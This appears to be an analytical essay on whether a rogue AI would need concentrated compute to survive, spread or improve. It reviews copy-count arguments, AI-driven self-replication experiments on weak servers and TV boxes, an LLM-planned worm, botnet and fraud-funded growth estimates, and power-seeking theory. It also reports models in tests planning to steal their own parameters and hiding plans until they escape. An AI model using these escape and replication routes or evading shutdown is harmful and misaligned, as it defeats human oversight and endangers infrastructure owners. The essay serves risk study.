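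The possible savings are large because AI companies have spent so much on exploration. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget for 2024. It based this on reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimate of what it cost to train the models released between April 2024 and March 2025, counting trial runs as research rather than final training. The remaining $4.5 billion therefore includes experiments at many scales, synthetic data and other work, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

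OpenAI's budget is good evidence that progress has depended on hardware, but it doesn't show how much of that hardware researchers needed. The company would have spent just as much if half its experiments had been unnecessary. If the whole $4.5 billion had gone to experiments and an AI could have made the same discoveries with half as many, they would still have cost more than $2 billion, far more than a university or a thief with a few servers could afford.

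To bring the cost down to $10 million, the AI would have to choose experiments 450 times as efficiently as OpenAI's researchers did. It would probably have to replace large experiments with small ones, and Gundlach and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it could. Even if it did, a large company could choose experiments equally well, run them on all its chips, and stay ahead.

### How much of the speed-up came from chips

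METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

If METR is right, AI must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) separates progress into better software and larger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total doubles to four units and larger training runs still contribute one, software has to contribute three. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, estimates that software progress must have become two to three times as fast.

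Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and experiment compute has grown no faster than before, a two- to threefold speed-up in software progress implies that researchers' effective labour has risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the current figure to perhaps ten times. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls, but neither number is precise enough for the match to mean much.

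In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the assumption about experiment compute. METR's finding covered training compute but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has a strong reason to buy them more chips. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), one employee told METR that only ideas and compute, not code, now limited the work.

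Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Making software progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute would require 5.3 times as much labour. If compute rises in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli therefore attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI and 36 to additional compute, and leaves the other 20% unexplained.

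This calculation infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records. It also assumes that the price of compute stays the same however much the company uses. If each doubling made further compute 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would have bought less of it, and AI's share would return to 80%. Public spending figures support the direction of Tadepalli's correction. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on chips and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $6.8 billion on research and inference compute in all of 2025. Some of that increase went to serving customers, so the figures don't establish the size of the correction.

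Much of the acceleration may instead have come from a new training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's ability scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same improvement a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise attributes the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models.

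This fits METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025, and it would help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. But a one-time change of method may not explain why Anthropic was still improving at the faster rate a year later. METR thinks AI explains most of that, but its reasons are redacted.

### The same AI in the hands of a small actor

Anthropic has both AI and chips, so it matters little to Anthropic which of them caused the acceleration. It matters more for an actor that obtains the AI but cannot buy chips, because that actor gets only the part of the gain that comes from AI labour. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. By the same formula, an actor with as much research labour as Anthropic but a thousandth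 of its research compute would progress at about 1/22 of Anthropic's speed. In practice the gap would be wider, because AI researchers also need chips to run on.

Any such figure extrapolates the formula far beyond the evidence. Anthropic's chips and its AI improved together, and nobody has published data from a company whose researchers got much better AI but lost most of their chips. The measured speed-up also comes mainly from AI helping Anthropic's staff, who still choose most of the problems. Some employees described early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training, but a runaway AI would have to do all of the work without staff.

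One of Anthropic's experiments used resources closer to those of a small actor. Favaro and Clark describe a group of Claude agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute, an amount many individuals could afford.

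But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. METR's agents also soon ran out of easy improvements to a small language model. A better test would give strong agents a small cluster for several months, let them choose their own experiments, and check whether their discoveries still worked in a much larger training run.

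## Running millions of copies on the computers that trained the model

Once a company finishes training a model, it can run copies on the same chips, while a thief who stole the model would have to find chips elsewhere. The company's chips can run many copies at once because training takes far more computing power than running one copy. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*.

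In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky based an argument about AI takeover on this difference. Earlier accounts had mostly relied on superintelligence, but Karnofsky thought human-level ability would be enough if there were enough copies.

### Karnofsky's argument

Suppose a developer trains an AI that can do any work a person can do remotely from a computer. Karnofsky estimated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, so their number might soon reach billions. If they worked together to disempower humanity, they would threaten civilisation even if none of them was cleverer than a person.

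The estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train the system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

One copy could therefore work for 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky chose figures consistent with an early arrival, around 2036, and noted that the report's central assumptions would give a higher number.

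### The calculation with present-day figures

Today's language models produce text in tokens, so the same calculation becomes

copies for a year = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per worker-year)

It needs three assumptions:

- **Training compute:** 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the *New York Times* figure for GPT-6 Astra.
- **Running cost:** 10¹² FLOP per token. A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so this corresponds to 500 billion parameters in use.
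- **Tokens per worker-year:** 50 tokens per second, day and night, or about 1.6 billion a year.

A year's work by one copy then takes 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the training compute would pay for about 600,000 copies.

This is about a five-hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, even though each copy needs only half the computing power he assumed (5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second). The figure is lower only because the training run is a thousand times smaller than his. If human-level AI arrives sooner and with less training than Karnofsky expected, its developer will have fewer copies to start with.

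The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Copies for a year |
|---|---|
| None | 600,000 |
| Running cost of 10¹¹ FLOP per token | 6 million |
| 60 million tokens per worker-year | 17 million |
| 100 times as many tokens per worker-year | 6,000 |
| Training run of 10³⁰ FLOP | 600 million |

The number of tokens in a year's work is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates it in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day uses about 240,000 tokens a day, or 60 million in a year of 250 working days. By this measure, a copy that produces 50 tokens a second without a break does the work of 26 people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a working year takes 200 million to 2 billion tokens, and the training compute could do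 the work of between 500,000 and 5 million people.

If an AI had to think at great length to reach human level, the same computers could run far fewer copies of it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes this point about models that need extra computing at the time of use to perform well. If each job took 100 times as many tokens, the number of copies would fall from 600,000 to 6,000.

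The last row of the table is probably too high, because larger training runs usually produce models that need more compute to run. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* gives a rule of thumb that the compute needed to run a model once is close to the square root of the compute used to train it. By that rule, a training run 1,000 times larger produces a model that needs about 32 times as much compute for each token. The number of copies would then rise to 20 million rather than 600 million.

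### Memory and chip speed

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, objected in *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) that Karnofsky had counted how much arithmetic the chips could do but ignored their memory. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. Ricón assumed that OpenAI had trained it on 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes each, which together could hold only about 90 copies. Even if later improvements multiplied this by 100, the chips would hold about 9,000 copies, far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million.

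Ricón is right that memory matters, but 90 is too low as a count of workers. A company can load a model's parameters once and use them for many separate conversations at once, with some extra memory for each conversation.

Memory also slows the chips down, since much of their time is spent idle until data arrives. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed when they run models for customers. If the chips reach 40% in training and 10% when running the copies, the estimate falls from 600,000 copies to about 150,000.

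However, the formula counts only the operations used in training, and the chips can still be used after training ends. After training such a model, Colossus 1, with its 300,000 H100-equivalents, could run about 600,000 copies at once at 10% of peak speed, for as long as its owner paid for electricity. The two corrections roughly cancel out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

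Estimates for real models vary just as widely. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity in autumn 2025 at about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. The estimates differ partly because an instance and a worker are different units. Epoch AI counts a digital worker as equivalent to a person only on tasks that AI can already do.

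### A condition the developer has already met

A developer that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP has already concentrated a great many resources before the model does anything. If hundreds of thousands of expert workers are enough for a takeoff, the condition in the concentration-first argument is already met, so the argument is not reassuring.

This also makes the acquisition argument easier to defend, because its supporters only have to explain how an AI could redirect the data centre it already runs on. The developer may even deliberately hand over much of the work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, automation will raise the effective workforce of each leading AI company from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

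Whether such a workforce would be a threat depends on what it can do. Epoch AI counts around 10,000 employees at the leading AI companies, so 600,000 copies would outnumber them sixty to one. That could make an enormous difference to AI research if enough chips were left for experiments. But the copies would equal only about 0.01% of the world's working-age population, and they would be far fewer than the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer.

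Karnofsky assumed a population of AIs comparable to humanity's. With the smaller figure, the number of copies alone no longer supports his claim that superintelligence is unnecessary. The copies would first have to multiply, by earning money for more hardware or by reducing the computing power each one needs, or each would have to be much more capable than a person.

Amodei assumes they would be better. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he rejects the view that it would inevitably choose to.

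Ricón also cares more about ability than numbers. He agrees with the essence of Karnofsky's argument, though he considers the scenario less likely. He thinks a single system with human-level intelligence, great speed, a perfect memory and better planning could be dangerous enough, however many agents it contains. Such a system would still need a large data centre, but to support its abilities rather than to run many copies.

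Karnofsky considered a second possibility, in which people cautiously limit human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computers. He thought this might be even more dangerous. Carl Shulman calls such a world "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone who could rent enough computing power could create a large population of AI workers. A single escaped AI would have little competition for the spare machines. Unlike the first possibility, this one depends on the acquisition argument, because the AI would have to gather resources for itself.

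### Coordination and shared errors

In Karnofsky's argument, many copies are dangerous only if they work together against people. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that they would, and leaves the reasons for other posts. In ordinary use, each copy of a chatbot works on a different person's request and can't see what the others are doing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's copies don't all work together, although companies run groups of them in parallel on difficult problems.

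Copies might cooperate more easily than people. Ricón points out that companies lose time to meetings, staff turnover and office politics. He imagines Google with employees who could share thoughts directly, remember whatever they liked and think 100 times faster, and judges that such a company could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

The comparison assumes that all the employees want the same thing. Copies with identical parameters would at least start with the same tendencies, but they would have different instructions and information. Amodei notes that AI models behave differently in different circumstances. A plan that appealed to a copy working on a security problem might not appeal to one doing a company's accounts, which might then report the plan.

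Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments to create a balance of power wouldn't help if the AI systems preferred to cooperate with one another against people. Such cooperation is more plausible between copies of one model than between models that competing companies trained separately.

Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes, so a copy that checks another's plan may well miss the same flaws. Their research would overlap for the same reason. Under Davidson and Houlden's middle assumption about duplicated work, 600 times as many researchers produce only about 46 times as much, even before accounting for any shortage of experiments. Amodei suggests that groups of copies could get extra training for particular tasks, which would make them less alike.

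Because the copies are similar, a developer who sees one misbehave in a test has evidence about all of them, but a fault that the tests miss is present in every copy.

### Dependence on human infrastructure

Even a perfectly coordinated AI population would need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips, which people now supply. In January 2026 Cotra proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power stations and data centres, mine quartz and turn it into chips. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that such a population will exist within ten years.

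The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In his debate with Cotra in Asterisk, he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He argues that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could recover the rest by trial and error.

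They also disagree about how many people a partly independent AI would still need. Cotra can imagine millions of robots that need only thousands of people to help them. Lee expects the number to be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site for the few jobs its robots cannot do.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could use human infrastructure until it had something better, running on existing computers and taking control of existing machines to build new ones. They add that humans built an industrial civilisation from nothing, and that a superintelligence would start with ours.

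This is a strong answer to the claim that an AI would have to build its own industry before it could do harm. But people would still have some power in the meantime, since the AI would need them to keep the machines running, whether willingly, unknowingly or under threat. Ricón thinks that without advanced nanotechnology, an AI would need either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots to gain any real advantage. He doubts that anyone could develop excellent robots without physical trials and experts on site.

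An AI's dependence on people protects them better against extinction than against a takeover. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. But Cotra thinks it's plausible that AI systems could take control of the world and keep it while people still did essential physical work for them.

### Switching off the data centres

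The copies in Karnofsky's main scenario run in large buildings whose owners can cut the power. He accepts that if people realised what was happening, they could shut down or attack the few areas with most of the servers and greatly reduce the number of copies. He therefore expects hostile AI systems to behave well until they have a base safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into providing one, or they might stay on the company's own servers and disguise what they were doing.

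In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies don't like to switch off a source of income. They say that when developers saw models planning to steal their own parameters, they explained the incidents away and kept the models running. Most such incidents happened in tests and caused no immediate harm, so they are weak evidence of how a company would act in an obvious emergency. They are better evidence that a company might ignore an early warning, which could matter more if a capable AI hid its plans until it had escaped.

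Ricón is more hopeful, because a model that needs a large data centre can't usefully copy itself to just any computer on the internet. If the main cloud companies protect their data centres well, most of the relevant computing power is safe, even if ordinary computers are not. Shulman, who reviewed Ricón's essay, replied that an AI could take over a large part of a data centre's computing power without the owners noticing. To stop it in time, the owners would need records of their chips' activity that the AI could not falsify.

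## Replication tests on servers and household devices

Ricón hopes that well-guarded data centres would contain a dangerous AI, but this would work only if the AI couldn't usefully run anywhere else. Researchers have been testing how much hardware a model needs to self-replicate, which means installing a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The most recent experiments used TV boxes that cost $55 each.

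### The baseline in 2025

Around the end of 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves, one in 50% of attempts and the other in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the work, points out gaps in the statistics. Each model also set its copy running on a separate file system, so it didn't have to find another computer or gain access to it. Copying files and starting a program, as the models did, is routine work for a system administrator.

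Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) developed *RepliBench*, a broader test, for the British government's AI Security Institute. It divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of its developer's systems, getting the copy to run on new computers, and staying there for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. The models could rent cloud servers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

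The AI Security Institute expected the consequences of self-replication to range from a minor annoyance, like a nasty spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. It wanted early warning because the damage might be especially hard to reverse.

Experiments in 2026 have made RepliBench's conclusion about getting copies to run on new computers out of date. They provide much less evidence on whether a model could support itself financially or survive for months while people tried to remove it.

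### Copies that make further copies

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, had models attempt the whole sequence. It built computers with four kinds of deliberate weakness and told an AI agent to break into one, install a model there along with the agent's own software and instructions, and start it running. The copy could then try the next computer. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reported the result as the first known demonstration of its kind.

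| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | about 5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Palisade had Claude and GPT install Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own parameters. Claude did not copy itself, so the 81% measures how well it could break into a weak computer and set up another model there.

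This affects how far a chain of copies could spread, because Qwen carries out every link after the first. If those links succeed 33% of the time, as the better Qwen model did, a chain of five has about a 1% chance of being completed. If every link succeeded 81% of the time, the chance would be about one in three.

However, a copy can try again after a failure. At a success rate of 33%, a copy that tries three computers before somebody deletes it produces one new copy on average, just enough to replace itself. The population grows if copies make more attempts than that and dies out if they make fewer. The threshold is the same as for Yudkowsky's k, but passing it increases only the number of copies, not their intelligence.

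The result for Qwen3.6-27B bears most directly on concentration because it shows that a model that can copy itself needs only one good chip. The model has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2020. It also did better than a Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters.

Palisade's targets were much easier to hack than most real ones. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes them as intentionally vulnerable. Palisade built a public simulator of what would happen if agents could spread as well in the real world as they did in the test, but nobody has measured whether they can. The agents were following instructions, so the study tested their ability to replicate, not whether they would choose to.

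A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it took over to plan its next moves. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on weaknesses chosen in advance, so repairing those weaknesses could stop them. The new worm worked out a different approach for each machine on a test network of Linux, Windows and household devices. It used the computing power of the machines it infected, so it could keep going without money or chips of its own.

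### A language model on fifteen TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested replication on much weaker hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They ran several separate experiments that are easy to confuse.

They first bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, for about $825 in total. They put a few layers of Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, on each box and connected the boxes on a local network. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. People did all the setup, so this experiment showed only that the hardware could run the model.

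At that speed, the boxes generate about 34,000 tokens a day. By Epoch AI's measure of human thought, they would need a week to match one working day of a person's thinking. If Gemma needed as many tokens as GPT-5 and were equally good at the work, a software task that takes a person an hour would take the boxes 3 to 30 days.

Another experiment tested whether a small model could get a second one running on unfamiliar machines. Instructions for running an AI model on one computer often fail on another because a driver is missing or a program is the wrong version. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, tried to set up the second small model on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming PC and a tiny Nvidia circuit board, and succeeded on eight.

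According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the model also did better when it could learn from earlier failures. Whenever a copy got stuck, a new one took over and started with the previous copy's notes. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference, because the small model could not come up with the right questions. A population of copies might therefore get better at spreading without new training, though better notes on installing software would not make it better at much else.

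The last experiment combined these steps. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across eight simulated Android devices on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

The tests were considerably simplified, and Zhou and Freeman write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security measures, and they call their own results an upper bound. The devices were programs running on rented cloud servers, which aren't slow like a real TV box. GLM-5.2 was also installing a model far smaller than itself. Models small enough for cheap devices can do many of the steps, but they still make mistakes when they have to carry out the whole sequence.

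The researchers forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. This is plausible given how quickly small models have improved. But the test uses weakened security, so a model could pass it and still fail on most real networks.

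Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes an amateur test of a 1-billion-parameter model on a small, cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model a list of three devices it could control. It wrote about 13 tokens per second, over thirty times as fast as the TV boxes. It correctly converted "about a third" to 33%, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. The 4-billion-parameter version would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. The test covered only six prompts on one machine, but it suggests that a model small enough for one household device is fast but unreliable, while a better one has to be spread over many devices, which makes it extremely slow.

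### Two million devices against a data centre

Criminals already control very large numbers of household devices. A botnet is a network of infected machines that someone directs from a distance, and one called Kimwolf had more than two million at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Zhou and Freeman used it to work out how much AI such a network could run. If every 15 devices form a group like theirs,

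2,000,000 devices ÷ 15 devices per copy ≈ 133,000 copies.

Wallstreetcn reports that these copies would produce 80,000 tokens per second, which it says is equal to about 40 H100s. The measured speed gives a lower total:

133,000 copies × 0.39 tokens per second ≈ 52,000 tokens per second.

Each group would have to produce 0.6 tokens per second to reach 80,000 in total. At the same conversion rate, 52,000 tokens per second would equal 26 H100s instead of 40.

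Even the estimate of 40 may be too high. This version of Gemma uses about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of two operations per parameter, it performs about 8 × 10⁹ operations per token. At 80,000 tokens per second, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, less than the peak speed of one H100. If real chips reach 10% of their peak when running models, six or seven H100s could do the work.

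The Colossus 1 data centre has 7,500 times the botnet's computing power even if 40 is correct, and OpenAI had more than 40,000 times the botnet's at the end of 2025. The number of copies is very misleading because the 133,000 copies would together write about as much as 1,000 copies running at 50 tokens per second, the speed assumed earlier for a model in a data centre, and each would be a much weaker model.

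A larger botnet would narrow the gap a little. Nokia Deepfield (2026), which sells protection against botnets, estimates that attackers could exploit 100 to 200 million consumer devices. If all of them were as good as the TV boxes, they would equal 2,000 to 4,000 H100s, or around 1% of Colossus 1.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double in number. Going from one group of boxes to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, or 51 days at three days each and about four months at a week each. That is slow for a worm and would give people time to react if they noticed it early.

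Even so, ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "a replicator like this would be challenging to shut down". There is no central building where someone could cut the power, so owners would have to clean or unplug millions of devices, and most people never think about the software on their TV box. A botnet can also do harm with hardly any computing power. Criminals already use hijacked TV boxes to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, which mainly requires internet connections.

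### Growing on earned or stolen money

A rogue AI with money could rent much better hardware. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents outside anyone's control growing into a large population. The agents could, for example, make money through a common fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask a company for a payment. METR estimated that agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could spend it on rented chips or on ordinary gaming cards, which METR thought made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running AI. If they spread their machines over many hidden sites, the authorities might fail to find most of them.

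If the agents spent $200 million a year renting chips at $2 per chip-hour, they would get 100 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 11,400 H100s running all year. Under the assumptions used for Colossus 1, these chips could run about 23,000 copies of a leading model, more than twice the number of people who work at the leading AI companies. Together, these copies would be far more dangerous than the population on TV boxes.

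This estimate assumes that someone will rent the agents the chips. Police struggle to stop online fraud, but a government could more easily require cloud companies to check customers' identities, and an AI that needed thousands of good chips would stand out. It is less clear that anyone could stop many small purchases. Each copy of a large model needs at least one well-equipped server, and honest businesses rent such servers every day.

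The agents would also have to compete with businesses and governments, which would have the same models or better ones and many more chips, and could use them to detect fraud and repair weak software. METR's finding of no decisive barrier to a large rogue population is therefore far from a prediction that one will appear. Its income estimate also assumes that the agents can take a share of a criminal market from people with years of experience.

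An agent might need even less hardware if it used somebody else's model. Many AI agents consist of a few text files of instructions and memories, which a company's model reads each time the agent acts. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that researchers have concentrated on stolen parameters, which are very large files and hard to move, and have overlooked agents like these. Copying such an agent requires only a little disk space and access to a model. It would be easier to start but also easier to stop, because the company that runs the model could close the account.

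### What outside experts doubt

Anthropic's chief executive has made a much stronger claim than Zhou and Freeman, warning that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). Security experts doubt this is feasible, according to *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026).

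The published experiments give more support to the experts. Ordinary botnets have infected millions of devices, so an AI botnet of that size is believable. The whole internet also includes banks, cloud companies and other constantly monitored networks, and no published replication test has used defences like theirs.

Moving the model could also expose the swarm. Even a compressed model of a few billion parameters takes up several gigabytes, and Wallstreetcn notes that internet providers could spot a TV box that suddenly began sending that much data. Better security on even some of the devices would also help. Britain, for example, has banned manufacturers from selling connected devices with weak default passwords. If such measures meant that each copy made fewer than one new copy on average, the swarm would shrink.

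People already do damage with cheap open models, and the experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about a runaway AI. The difference may matter little to the owner of an infected computer. But a criminal needs money and can go to prison, so the police can stop a person in ways that would not work on a self-sufficient program.

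### Surviving takes less than improving

All these figures concern how an AI could survive and spread. Training a better model would take much more computing power. The table shows how long different owners would need for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, if they used all their chips at 40% utilisation.

| Who controls the chips | Equivalent in H100s | Time for the run |
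|---|---|---|
| Botnet of 2 million devices | 40 | 2,000 years |
| Botnet of 200 million devices | 4,000 | 20 years |
| AI with $200 million a year for rent | 11,400 | 7 years |
| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 3 months |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 17 days |

The botnet times are far too optimistic because the comparison with H100s is based on running a model. Training one requires more memory and much more communication between devices. A TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory could hold only a tiny part of a large model during training and would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from other homes.

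The AI with $200 million is a more serious case, because in one year its chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-5. A rogue AI that became a very successful criminal could afford a large training run if it could rent the chips in one place and stop running its other copies during training. It would still have only 1/250 of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, with no chips left for experiments during the run.

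Anthropic thinks that once models can fully improve themselves, progress will depend almost entirely on available computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. In that case, an AI scattered across household devices would fall further behind the laboratories every month, however many copies it had.

The replication studies thus count against the concentration-first argument's claim that an AI needs concentrated resources to survive and do harm, but not much against its claim that an AI needs them to improve. The acquisition argument requires an AI that can go from surviving and doing harm to improving. An AI running on a swarm of TV boxes would have to steal or earn access to good chips, and nobody has shown a model doing that outside a test.

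If Byrnes's guess is right, 40 H100s could train his brain-like algorithm in about two weeks, which would remove most of this difference. Training it on TV boxes would take much longer, but an AI with a modest income could rent enough chips for a few tens of thousands of dollars.

With today's methods, a rogue AI might also improve without training anything. Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm could download its model from a public website instead of carrying it. It could later download a newer one, and open-weight models trail the leading ones by only a few months. Companies with enormous concentrated computing power would then have paid for the improvement. However, the newer model might not share its predecessor's aims and could refuse to continue.

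## Whether a capable AI would gather resources for itself

An AI spread across household devices would need good chips to train a stronger model, and supporters of the acquisition argument expect it to try to get them. The writer Jason Crawford (2023) traces this expectation to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems would have "basic drives" to survive, improve themselves and obtain resources, whatever goals people gave them.

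Four years later Nick Bostrom divided the idea into two theses. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent system might have no goal except to calculate the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that such a system would still share some intermediate goals with most other intelligent systems. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and people who might switch it off would threaten the calculation. For similar reasons, Bostrom expected it to protect its present goals and seek better technology.

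An AI's ability to get the resources it wanted would depend on how strong everyone else was. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control of the world, if it got far enough ahead of rival projects. It could then take resources openly. A weaker system with the same goal would have to trade for them, hide what it was doing, or manage without them.

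In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) treats seeking power and gaining it as separate steps in an argument with six premises. One premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power over people. The next is that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.

### What the power theorem proves

The pi example might be unrepresentative, so Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove something about most goals at once in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They model the world as a set of situations, called states, with moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number of points, and an optimal policy is a set of choices that collects as many points as possible.

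Power, in this model, is the ability to do well under many different reward functions. The power of a state s is

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the best total an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is what it gets for being there already. The average runs over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later points count, and the fraction in front converts a total into points per step.

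Suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a room with two spots, where it can stay at the one it prefers. The shutdown state and each of the two spots are worth a random number of points between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. The room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two.

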